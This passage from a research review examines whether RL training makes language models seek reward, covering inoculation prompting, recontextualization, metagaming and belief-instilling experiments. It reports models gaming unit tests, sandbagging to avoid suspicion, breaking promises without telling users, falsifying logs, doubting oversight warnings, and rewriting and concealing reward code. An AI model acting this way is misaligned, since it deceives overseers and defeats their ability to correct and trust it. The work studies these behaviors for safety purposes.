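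But the experiment doesn't confirm that variety itself helps. Runs that saw the same 400 problems eight times did at least as well as the count predicted, so repetition could supply the successes that a rare pattern needs. Also, variety matters in the toy model because a separate local skill for each rule competes with switching, and the puzzles had no such competing skills.

### Reward is only one candidate

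Even if training favors a general motive over a patchwork of motives, the general motive need not be reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that everything that makes reward-seeking plausible applies equally to several similar goals, which are also simple, work in every environment, and don't require a long-term plan. Two of these goals, mentioned earlier, are the rewards that follow a model's current action and the model's influence in deployment.

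Details of the algorithm can determine whether selection favors a model that gambles for very high rewards or one that pursues influence directly. Under PPO's clipping, for example, reward beyond a certain point brings no extra influence, so selection would favor the model that pursues influence directly.

GRPO gives a correct response more weight when the rest of its group fails. Redwood Research points out that training would therefore reinforce a response that managed to sabotage the others. This could produce a model that tries to outperform its copies, not just do well.

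*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) describes a model that wants reward for every copy that shares its parameters. Text about AI systems usually treats all the copies as one individual, so a model might start out with this goal. Training selects against it only when episodes affect one another. For example, developers might reward a model separately for admitting that it cheated on an earlier task. A model that cares only about its current reward would confess, while one that cares about its copies' rewards might stay silent so that they could keep cheating.

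Current training rarely links episodes like this, so the pressure is weak. The essay's tentative guess is that 55 percent of reward-seekers in the near future would care only about the current episode, 25 percent would care about later episodes and hide this to avoid retraining, and 20 percent would care about later episodes without hiding it. These figures are not based on measurements.

### What the graph leaves out

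The basic graph omits a step between reward and deployment, in which developers test their models and retrain or discard those that behave badly. Mallen and Shlegeris note that this step changes which motives are fittest. Testing tends to remove a model that cares only about its current reward, because that model has no reason to hide its motive from the testers. A model that wants influence in deployment has a reason to hide its motive, since being caught could keep it from being deployed. Testing can therefore select for the intended motive or for better concealment, depending on how much the testers can detect.

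The graph also treats training as a single repeated episode. If an early penalty teaches a model never to try a certain hack, it may never discover a subtler version that would earn more reward. The result then depends on the order of events, which the graph doesn't represent.

Oliver Habryka, of the forum LessWrong, praised the model but pointed out that it omits reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and revises them. Mallen later agreed that this was the most important omission and wrote that reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. Mallen also expects AI systems to influence one another's motives through something like culture, once they can stay coherent long enough.

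Redwood Research gives two reasons why reward-seeking in particular might not survive a model's reflection on its goals. A model whose goal is limited to the current episode has little reason to preserve that goal for the future, so even a weak long-term goal could gradually displace it. "Reward" may also stop having a clear meaning for a model that is no longer in training, or that could control the reward process itself.

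One copy could be enough to start such a change. A Redwood Research essay describes how it might adopt an ambitious goal, by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. The essay cites as a precedent xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on X after the persona spread from one conversation to another.

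## When the same rewarded samples teach different motives

Training gives equal weight to responses that earn equal reward, whatever the motives behind them. But the weight is only one part of an update. If a response consists of reasoning $z$ and a final answer $a$, the update for prompt $x$ and weight $w$ is

$$w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z).$$

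Even when a grader checks only the answer, its score also weights the reasoning in the sample. The gradient also depends on the prompt $x$, and developers can train on a response under a different prompt from the one that produced it. Several experiments since 2025 have kept the answers or the rewards the same and changed the reasoning or the prompt.

### Honest answers that teach gaming

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model game its tests by training it only on answers that didn't game them. Each programming problem came with one wrong test, which a program could pass only by handling that case separately. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this required special cases, and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. It gamed the tests in 28 percent of its responses. They selected honest responses from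 ten per problem, then used a model judge and manual checks to remove any remaining gamed solutions, which left 146 examples.

They then fine-tuned the same model on these examples after deleting the instruction from the prompts. On new problems of the same kind, the model gamed the tests significantly more often than before. When they left the instruction in the prompts, the model gamed the tests less often than before.

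Azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase to the reasoning in the training data. That reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest examples, included an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and identified a test as wrong in 20 percent. Some examples discussed a special case before giving the correct program. Such thoughts are a natural response to a prompt that includes the instruction, but when the instruction is removed, the model learns to bring them up unasked.

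A hypothetical example shows how this can outweigh the honest answers. Suppose a model initially reasons about passing the tests in 10 percent of responses. It games the tests in half of those responses and 2 percent of the rest, or 7 percent overall. Training raises the share of test-focused reasoning to 32 percent, as in the data, but lowers the rate of gaming to 35 percent after such reasoning and 1 percent otherwise. The overall rate still rises to 12 percent, because the model reasons about the tests more often. If the model had started with test-focused reasoning in 60 percent of responses, training would have lowered that share to 32 percent and the overall rate of gaming from 31 to 12 percent.

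Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. Afterwards, GPT-4o gamed more often, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high rates to begin with, gamed less often. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more gaming than keeping it. Testing different models matters because a model can pick up traits from hidden patterns in text that a closely related model wrote. Such patterns can't fully explain an effect that carries over to different models, though they may have added to it in GPT-4o-mini, where it was strongest.

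The experiment didn't include a run on the final answers alone, which would test the explanation directly. Several commenters expected the effect to mostly disappear in such a run. The results come from a single programming dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. The researchers don't think this mechanism explains why frontier models game tests today.

Turner counts the result as evidence for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter replied that the experiment supports a narrower claim, that training makes written reasoning more likely because it is part of the text the model is trained on. The commenter seems right, because training can also strengthen hidden computations that played no part in a response, as the earlier example of two programming styles showed.

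### Requesting the unwanted behavior

If deleting a request for gaming makes a model learn more gaming, adding one might have the opposite effect. Two groups independently developed this idea, called *inoculation prompting*, in 2025.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed the one visible test but didn't solve the problem. In some runs, they added a request for such programs to every training prompt. When tested without the request, the models from these runs wrote fewer such programs and solved more problems than a model trained on the plain prompts. With two of the four wordings of the request, they also solved more problems than the original model, although none of the training programs solved its problem. Unrelated requests, such as avoiding a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't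 come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

The usual explanation is that a request makes the behavior less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. A model with two adjustable numbers illustrates this. Let the probability of gaming be

$$p = \sigma(b + c\,s),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the prompt contains the instruction and 0 otherwise. The number $b$ is the general tendency to game, and $c$ is the effect of the instruction. Set $b = -3$, so the model games 5 percent of the time under plain prompts. Then train it on gamed samples alone, each with a weight of one, until $p$ reaches 0.99 under the training prompt. If that prompt includes the instruction, every step adds equally to $b$ and $c$.

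| Instruction in the training prompts | $c$ at the start | Gaming under the training prompt, before | Gaming under the training prompt, after | Gaming under a plain prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Weak request to game | 1 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Strong request to game | 6 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

All four runs use the same samples and weights and fit them equally well, but the resulting models behave very differently under plain prompts.

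Wichers and colleagues give a more general formula for this. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait in the training data and $T_s$ the level that the instruction elicits before training. Training with the instruction then changes the trait under plain prompts by

$$k\,(T^* - T_s),$$

where $k$ is the fraction of the learned change that carries over to plain prompts. In the table, $k$ is one half if we measure the trait by its score $b + cs$. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 mini, covering traits such as brevity and playfulness, it was close to 1.

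The formula predicts that instructions which elicit more of the behavior before training will protect better. In four tests, the correlation between elicitation and protection ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the Qwen coding test, however, none of the instructions elicited any gaming before training. Wichers and colleagues suspect that this model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. The instructions still protected it, so initial surprise can't be the whole explanation. The method can also be sensitive to wording. In a test on agreeing with users' mistakes, changing "behave" to "respond" in one instruction made that instruction much less effective.

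Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a broader side effect called *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan and colleagues added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts of three datasets that cause this. The broad misbehavior fell sharply, but the models still learned the narrow behavior and showed it even when prompted without the added sentence.

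An instruction's effect also depends on how the model interprets it. A sentence that resembled a working instruction but didn't mention flawed code gave no protection. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on Spanish answers in capital letters under the instruction "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals but picked up much less of the Spanish, about as little as if the instruction had asked for Spanish directly. A matching instruction about Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

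### Sampling under one prompt and training under another

*Recontextualization* reverses the procedure that made GPT-4o-mini game its tests. It samples responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains the model on them under a more permissive one. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, by Azarbal, Gillioz, Turner and others, reports that this reduces several kinds of gaming even though the reward stays flawed.

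| Method | Prompt during sampling | Prompt during training | Gaming under plain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on honest answers without the instruction | Encourages gaming | Neutral | Can rise, even if every answer is honest |
| Inoculation prompting on fixed data | None, because others supply the responses | Requests gaming | Lower than with neutral training prompts |
| Recontextualization | Discourages gaming, or neutral | More permissive than the sampling prompt | Lower than with one prompt throughout |

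On programming problems with an incorrect test, ordinary training to pass the tests raised the rate of gaming to about 33 percent. When the researchers generated samples with an instruction not to game and trained the model on them with an instruction to game, the rate was about 11 percent, and the model correctly solved more than 53 percent of the problems. On chat tasks, using the same prompt for both sampling and training increased gaming whether the prompt encouraged it, discouraged it or was neutral.

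They also tested recontextualization in reinforcement learning, using GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model was trained with a lie detector that missed 30 percent of lies, and it scored undetected lies higher than the truth. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Recontextualization, which sampled responses with an instruction to be honest and removed that instruction for training, lowered the rate by 1.7 points.

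That version changes the samples as well as the prompt. In a cleaner comparison, the model generates samples under a neutral prompt, and the researchers add an instruction to lie only when training on them, so the first batch has the same responses and rewards as in ordinary training. This version also did better than ordinary training when the researchers gave deceptive responses no credit. But the mismatch between the sampling and training prompts also interacts with GRPO's clipping and restrains the updates, so even random instructions can help. The instruction's meaning still mattered, but it accounts for only part of the benefit.

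Recontextualization doesn't improve on ordinary training when the grader is already good. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, ordinary training cut deception from 11.2 to 4.4 percent, while recontextualization cut it only to 6.0 percent.

### Misbehavior behind a cue

In the two-number model, the strongly inoculated policy still games 99 percent of the time when it sees the instruction. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real models, where the instruction was not the only trigger.

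One of their datasets mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, a model trained on it gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when prompts used the same formatting as those 90 examples. They inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when roleplaying. Most of these models called themselves Hitler nearly every time when the prompt included the instruction and almost never when it didn't. Some opposite instructions, such as never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at substantial rates. The two-number model doesn't predict this, because it treats the instruction as a simple switch.

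Dubiński and colleagues also tested whether training on a model's own responses avoids the problem. They asked models for wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned models on those answers with the request still in the prompt. When they repeated the request in unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6 percent after training on another model's. Training on its own responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

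Including the reasoning in the training data helped too. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misaligned answers under the repeated request fell from 6.3 percent without the reasoning to 3.1 percent with it. The reasoning typically explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which gave the behavior an innocent explanation. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, reasoning about special cases made the model less honest even though the answer it accompanied was honest. So training on reasoning can help or harm, depending on how the reasoning presents the behavior.

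### How far gaming spreads

*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, used supervised fine-tuning to study what happens when developers reward gaming without inoculation. In its examples, users request something harmless and mention a crude measure of success, such as length or the presence of keywords, and the assistant satisfies the measure at the expense of the request. Tan and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on this data became misaligned in unrelated conversations, while models fine-tuned on closely matched examples without gaming did not.

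Supervised training on low-stakes gaming can also increase gaming on tasks with higher stakes. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on gaming with minor harms raised the rate of successful gaming on tasks with serious harms from 28 to 78 percent. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight raised the rate from 23 to 50 percent on tasks where successful gaming required evading oversight. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so this is narrower generalization than from gaming to misconduct in general.

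In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to game Anthropic training environments during reinforcement learning became broadly misaligned. As Dubiński and colleagues summarize, later safety training with human feedback eliminated the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

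Both kinds of training can lead a model from gaming to misbehavior that nobody rewarded. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so their figures don't show which kind of training spreads the misbehavior further. The choice of model alone can make a large difference. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After supervised fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models gamed unfamiliar ones significantly more often, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to. Qwen models were also very slow to learn gaming from reinforcement learning without such a request.

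Inoculation has produced mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Steering RL training* found that it gave only modest protection against learning to game the reward, and that results varied widely between runs. This is consistent with MacDiarmid and colleagues' figure, which refers to the wider misalignment. Tan and colleagues' models likewise kept the narrow behavior while losing most of the broad behavior.

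### What a score leaves undetermined

The equivalences between reinforcement learning and supervised learning concern how much weight each method gives a particular response to a particular prompt. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, the same honest answers with the same weights moved a model in opposite directions, depending on whether the prompt contained an instruction. So neither the reward nor the choice between the two methods determines what a model learns from a sample. This fits the earlier point that a weighted log-likelihood update can pass on a demonstrator's goals.

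Better records of training wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that someone with every prompt, sample, score, probability and gradient from a training run with an automatic grader still can't tell which rewarded answers were truly correct, because different assumptions about correctness fit the same record. Motives are similarly hard to identify when several of them would have produced the same samples, although researchers can also test the trained model in new situations.

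Most of these studies count gaming or misaligned answers, which is weaker evidence about motives than changing what a model believes about its grader and measuring how its behavior shifts. Højmark and colleagues changed those beliefs and found that versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to game shifted their behavior toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 points for the original model. The other studies' results could reflect new goals, a changed self-image, or habits tied to particular cues.

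Few experiments compare supervised and reinforcement learning on matched samples. MacDiarmid and colleagues came close when they rewrote the prompts of recorded episodes to permit gaming and fine-tuned a model on the result. The model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tests, whereas reinforcement learning had produced much less misalignment when the prompts permitted gaming during both sampling and training. But the samples differed as well as the training method, because fine-tuning used recorded responses to the original prompts, while reinforcement learning used fresh responses to the prompts that permitted gaming.

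A stricter test would save every batch from a reinforcement learning run, including the prompts and the final weight on each sample, and use the batches for supervised training on a second copy of the starting model. With the same batch order and optimizer settings, every update would be the same calculation, so the second copy would end up with the same parameters and therefore the same motives. Researchers could then drop the failures, shuffle the batches or draw all the samples from the starting model, one change at a time, to find which difference between the methods affects motives.

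## Experiments that measure reward-seeking

To find out which features of training affect a model's motives, researchers need to measure those motives after training. They can't rely on the rewards the model earned in training, because a good grader gives the same rewards to a model that shares its developers' aims and to one that only seeks approval.

Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training tasks don't separate the two either. Moving the coin around during training would probably have taught the CoinRun agent to look for the coin, because running right would have earned less reward. The same fix doesn't work for reward-seeking, because training discourages a behavior by giving it less reward, and a competent reward-seeker does whatever earns more. Penalizing its bad behavior may teach it only what this grader checks for.

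### What models write about their graders

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about graders. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) tracked *metagaming*, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's own story, through a capabilities-focused stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. Metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. Explicit suspicion by the model that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the capability tests. Metagaming also rose in a test where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend.

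However, the amount of metagaming predicts behavior poorly. The table compares o3 at the end of that stage with the released model, which also went through safety training. In the first test, the model can falsify logs to avoid a penalty. In the second, it learns that a high score will block its deployment.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after (%) | Misaligned actions, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
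| Falsifying logs | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |

In the first test, Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the released model became honest for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

Single transcripts are also hard to interpret. In one from Højmark and colleagues, a late o3 checkpoint read in its prompt that its grader preferred double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The model noted that a good score required double quotes, but it wondered whether the dataset was testing its loyalty to the higher authority and used single quotes. It went against the stated grader, possibly to satisfy an imagined one. In another transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

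Højmark and colleagues also summarize Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. During testing, Claude Mythos Preview got unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Over the course of training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning out. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell.

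The Fable 5 result is stronger evidence than a transcript because it comes from an intervention. But suppressing a representation doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the grader wanted something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues of their work, classifies Anthropic's findings as grader awareness, not as direct measurements of reward-seeking.

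### Stating the grader's preference in the prompt

The simplest way to change a model's belief about its grader is to state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues tried this on short Python problems. One version of the prompt said the grader preferred one coding style and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. A second version swapped the preferences. The test correctly identified models that the researchers had instructed to please a particular authority.

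It also detected reward-seeking in both an early and a late o3 checkpoint, but couldn't establish which had more. The answer depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. In five other prompt-based tests, the early checkpoint scored higher on two, the late one scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth. With GPT-5.5, adding a one-line label that encourages models to think about a task's hidden purpose turned gaps of 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor into gaps of 9 and 5 points against it.

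Højmark and colleagues suspect that capable models recognize the stated conflict as a test and try to guess what the tester wants. The late checkpoint is also worse at following instructions in general, which shrinks its gaps for reasons unrelated to graders.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Their main method therefore changes the model's belief through training rather than through the prompt. *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. One, a script for an instructional video, reported that solutions using list comprehensions passed 96 percent of graders' code-quality checks. The documents describe only what someone prefers, not how AI systems respond, so the model can't copy a response from them.

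Early trials gave each model a belief about a single authority, and the results were useless. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read documents about a fictional European law that required list comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too. Similarly, a model that wants to help users might infer users' preferences from the grader's.

To prevent this, they train two copies of the model on opposite pairs of claims. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers style $f$ and another authority prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The measure is

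$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{other opposes it}) - P(f \mid \text{grader opposes } f,\ \text{other prefers it}).$$

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader over the opposing authority. That authority is the community of users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law, which is a control and should have little effect. The style choices are comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and two ways of handling errors, none of which affects whether a program is correct.

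This gap differs from the measure $S$ defined earlier, which changed beliefs about the grader and kept beliefs about users fixed. Suppose that the log-odds of choosing $f$ are $b + g\,s_G + d\,s_D$, where $s_G$ is 1 if the model believes the grader prefers $f$ and −1 if it believes the opposite, and $s_D$ does the same for the other authority. The numbers $g$ and $d$ are the pulls of the two authorities. The difference in log-odds between the copies is then

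$$(b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d).$$

A gap of zero means that the two authorities influence the model equally, so a strongly reward-seeking model can still show no gap. The gap can grow because the grader's influence increases or because the other authority's influence decreases. The comparison with European law helps distinguish these cases, because a law that barely influences the model has little influence to lose. Højmark and colleagues report most results in log-odds because a rate already close to 0 or 100 percent can change only slightly in that direction.

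### Checks on models with known aims

They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. To make each version, they told the model to serve one authority, kept the samples in which it did, rewrote the reasoning to present this as the model's own goal, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On short Python problems, each version's gaps favored the authority it had learned to please. For the use of comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points in favor of the grader over users, compared with 29 for the original model.

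This result is also relevant to the comparison between supervised and reinforcement learning, because ordinary supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples produced a model whose choices depended heavily on its beliefs about a grader.

The user-pleasing version did less well, siding slightly with the grader over users on three of four coding tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, since the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader and this version had learned its role least thoroughly. Training still moved its gaps toward users on all four tests. Changes in the gap therefore seem more reliable than its sign, especially since small differences between the sets of documents could favor one authority.

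A more independent check used two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, during which they learned to edit the unit tests. The table shows the gap in the models' use of comprehensions on short Python problems, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

| Model | Gap before reward-hacking training | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
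| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the change suggests that these models learned something broader than one specific behavior. However, the Kimi model's gaps were small or negative on a test involving promises.

The gpt-oss-120b gap against users alone rose from 29 to 83 points, almost the same as after supervised training on grader-pleasing samples. The match is partly a coincidence, since the two training sets had little in common, but either method can produce a large gap.

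### Four checkpoints from one training run

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from the capabilities stage of o3's training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions. They measured coding style in 14 tests. Ten of these tests involve a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

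The average gap in the grader's favor across the 14 tests trended upward over training for all three opposing authorities. The table gives the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first.

| Test | Grader or users | Grader or leadership | Grader or European law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Promises | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
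| Ethical dilemmas | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Longer programming exercises | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the ten dilemma-based tests, 20 of the 30 probabilities were above 0.95. The test with realistic programming exercises was the weakest of the original four, so the trend may not hold in everyday coding.

The control comparisons don't include the grader. Their probabilities for the average were 0.623 for users against leadership, 0.835 for leadership against European law and 0.980 for users against European law. The last comparison probably rose as well, but all three changed much less than the comparisons with the grader. These probabilities account for the limited number of responses but not for variation between fine-tuning runs, because each setting had only one run per direction. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five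 times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within six points, although the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80 percent.

The most serious alternative explanation is that later checkpoints are better at recalling the documents. Among responses with the longest reasoning on the ten dilemma-based tests, about 1 percent from the first checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims, compared with 11 percent from the last. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the claims correctly, and the average gap still rose. But this filter kept at most 1.1 percent of the first checkpoint's responses on any of those ten tests, so the repeated analysis is weak evidence against this explanation.

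When the checkpoints did recall the documents, their reasoning was almost exclusively about the grader. This focus may itself be part of becoming reward-seeking, or it may arise because graders have more to do with code than users or executives do. Comparing the grader with Python's official style guide would help separate these explanations, but Højmark and colleagues haven't done this.

### Promises that depend on the grader

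Because coding style is harmless, another experiment tested honesty. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to complete a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
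|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before reading any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. The larger change was the fall to 9 percent, even though the documents that produced it said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only the 9 percent would think that the model valued honesty.

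In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run unit tests, made the promise and broke it without telling the user. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

The scenarios in the documents resembled the promise test, so the test was easier for the model than applying a belief to an unfamiliar situation would be. The experiment is still the clearest evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks a grader wants.

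### How far the results extend

The o3 evidence comes from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to find documents that reliably influenced behavior, so a gap of zero on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents were unsuitable.

The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues didn't compare the models broadly before and after fine-tuning. One of their checks suggests caution. After fine-tuning, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit tests edited them in only 2 percent of cases, no more than the original model. But it still passed a deliberately impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original.

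More capable models might also notice that someone has implanted a belief in them. A search through about 80,000 responses found only one that voiced this suspicion, but the search could not detect suspicions that were not written down.

*a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), a follow-up to the metagaming study, gives the model a direct instruction to output one kind of number and a hint that another kind will earn reward. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3, even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that it had to decode by reasoning. It still sometimes followed the hint when warned that people would review every such case, and in some transcripts it decided that the warning was a bluff.

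In the comments on that post, its author and a reader disagreed about the model's motive. The author wrote that the model guesses so elaborately about what each prompt is really for that "we can't tell what it is". The reader replied that a schemer would hide such behavior, so the model was probably close to wanting reward for its own sake. Honest tests, which Redwood Research expects to expose ordinary reward-seekers at first, rely on the same reasoning. The author answered that a schemer might see little need to hide it, since misbehavior of this degree doesn't lead developers to retrain a model or delay its release. The belief experiments don't settle the question either, because they would give the same result for both motives.

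The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026). The essay accepts that models adapt to what they think graders want, but suggests they may do so mainly in situations that look graded. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated so often in tests by the evaluation group METR that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. In nostalgebraist's daily programming work, the same model hardly ever cheats.

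The essay attributes most of models' annoying behavior in ordinary use to reflexes, which persist even after a user shows that they don't work. For example, Fable 5 can explain why a user dislikes one of its verbal tics and then repeat it. By the definitions used here, such a tic is a habit. In the comments, a researcher behind the belief experiments objected that models also game coding tasks in everyday use.

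Nostalgebraist presents the idea as a hypothesis to test, based mostly on personal experience. The hypothesis is compatible with Højmark and colleagues' results, which come mostly from short programming tasks. Running the same pairs of copies on prompts with no sign of a grader would test it directly.

### Acting on the reward itself

In all these experiments, the models do what they believe a grader prefers, which is different from tampering with the reward itself. The best-known experiment on tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues. They trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist. They then gave the model access to code that computed its reward, which it hadn't encountered in training.

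The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.14 percent, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the first model's training on milder gaming almost certainly made tampering more likely.

Turner cites the same experiment as support for the view that models don't pursue reward for its own sake, but gives the count as 8 in 33,000, which is closer to the number of concealed changes than to the total. With either count, the model left its reward unchanged in more than 99.8 percent of trials. This is good evidence that gaming one task rarely leads to tampering in another, but weaker evidence about motives. A reward-seeking model might not tamper because it overlooks the opportunity or expects a penalty, and a model that does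 tamper might only be extending a habit of editing files.

Turner has also made two predictions and stated what would prove each one wrong. The first is that nobody will publish a credible demonstration of a system that meets all three conditions in this table.

| Condition | Closest evidence from 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses more reward without the task over the task without more reward, more than 70 percent of the time and in diverse settings | A late o3 checkpoint gave an even number to please a grader when the user had asked for an odd one | No |
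| Acquired this behavior through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations | The o3 checkpoints came from a capabilities run | Probably, for their sensitivity to graders |
| Tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering or by deceiving whatever assigns it | Redwood's models edited unit tests, and Mythos Preview disguised how it had obtained its answers | Partly, in other models |

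The first condition is the furthest from being met. The number task does set the user's request against reward, but it is one artificial task. In the style tests, the program works whichever style the model picks, and in the promise test, the model completes the task by breaking the promise. The 87 percent result therefore doesn't count toward the 70 percent threshold.

The second condition excludes the grader-pleasing version of gpt-oss-120b, which learned from demonstrations. It probably doesn't exclude the o3 checkpoints, because the documents described graders' preferences without showing any system acting on them. As for the third condition, the o3 checkpoints searched for and read grading files in up to a third of samples in some tests, but reading a grader isn't the same as altering it. Editing unit tests is a borderline case.

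No single system in these studies meets all three conditions, so the first prediction still stands on this evidence.

Turner's second prediction is about what causes the behavior. It would fail only if the first prediction failed and there were also evidence that the behavior came from reinforcement learning rather than from stories about reward-seeking AI in the pretraining text. For example, the behavior might appear in a model trained on no text about AI. The o3 results can't provide such evidence because they show how the checkpoints changed during reinforcement learning, but not whether they would have changed in the same way without those stories.
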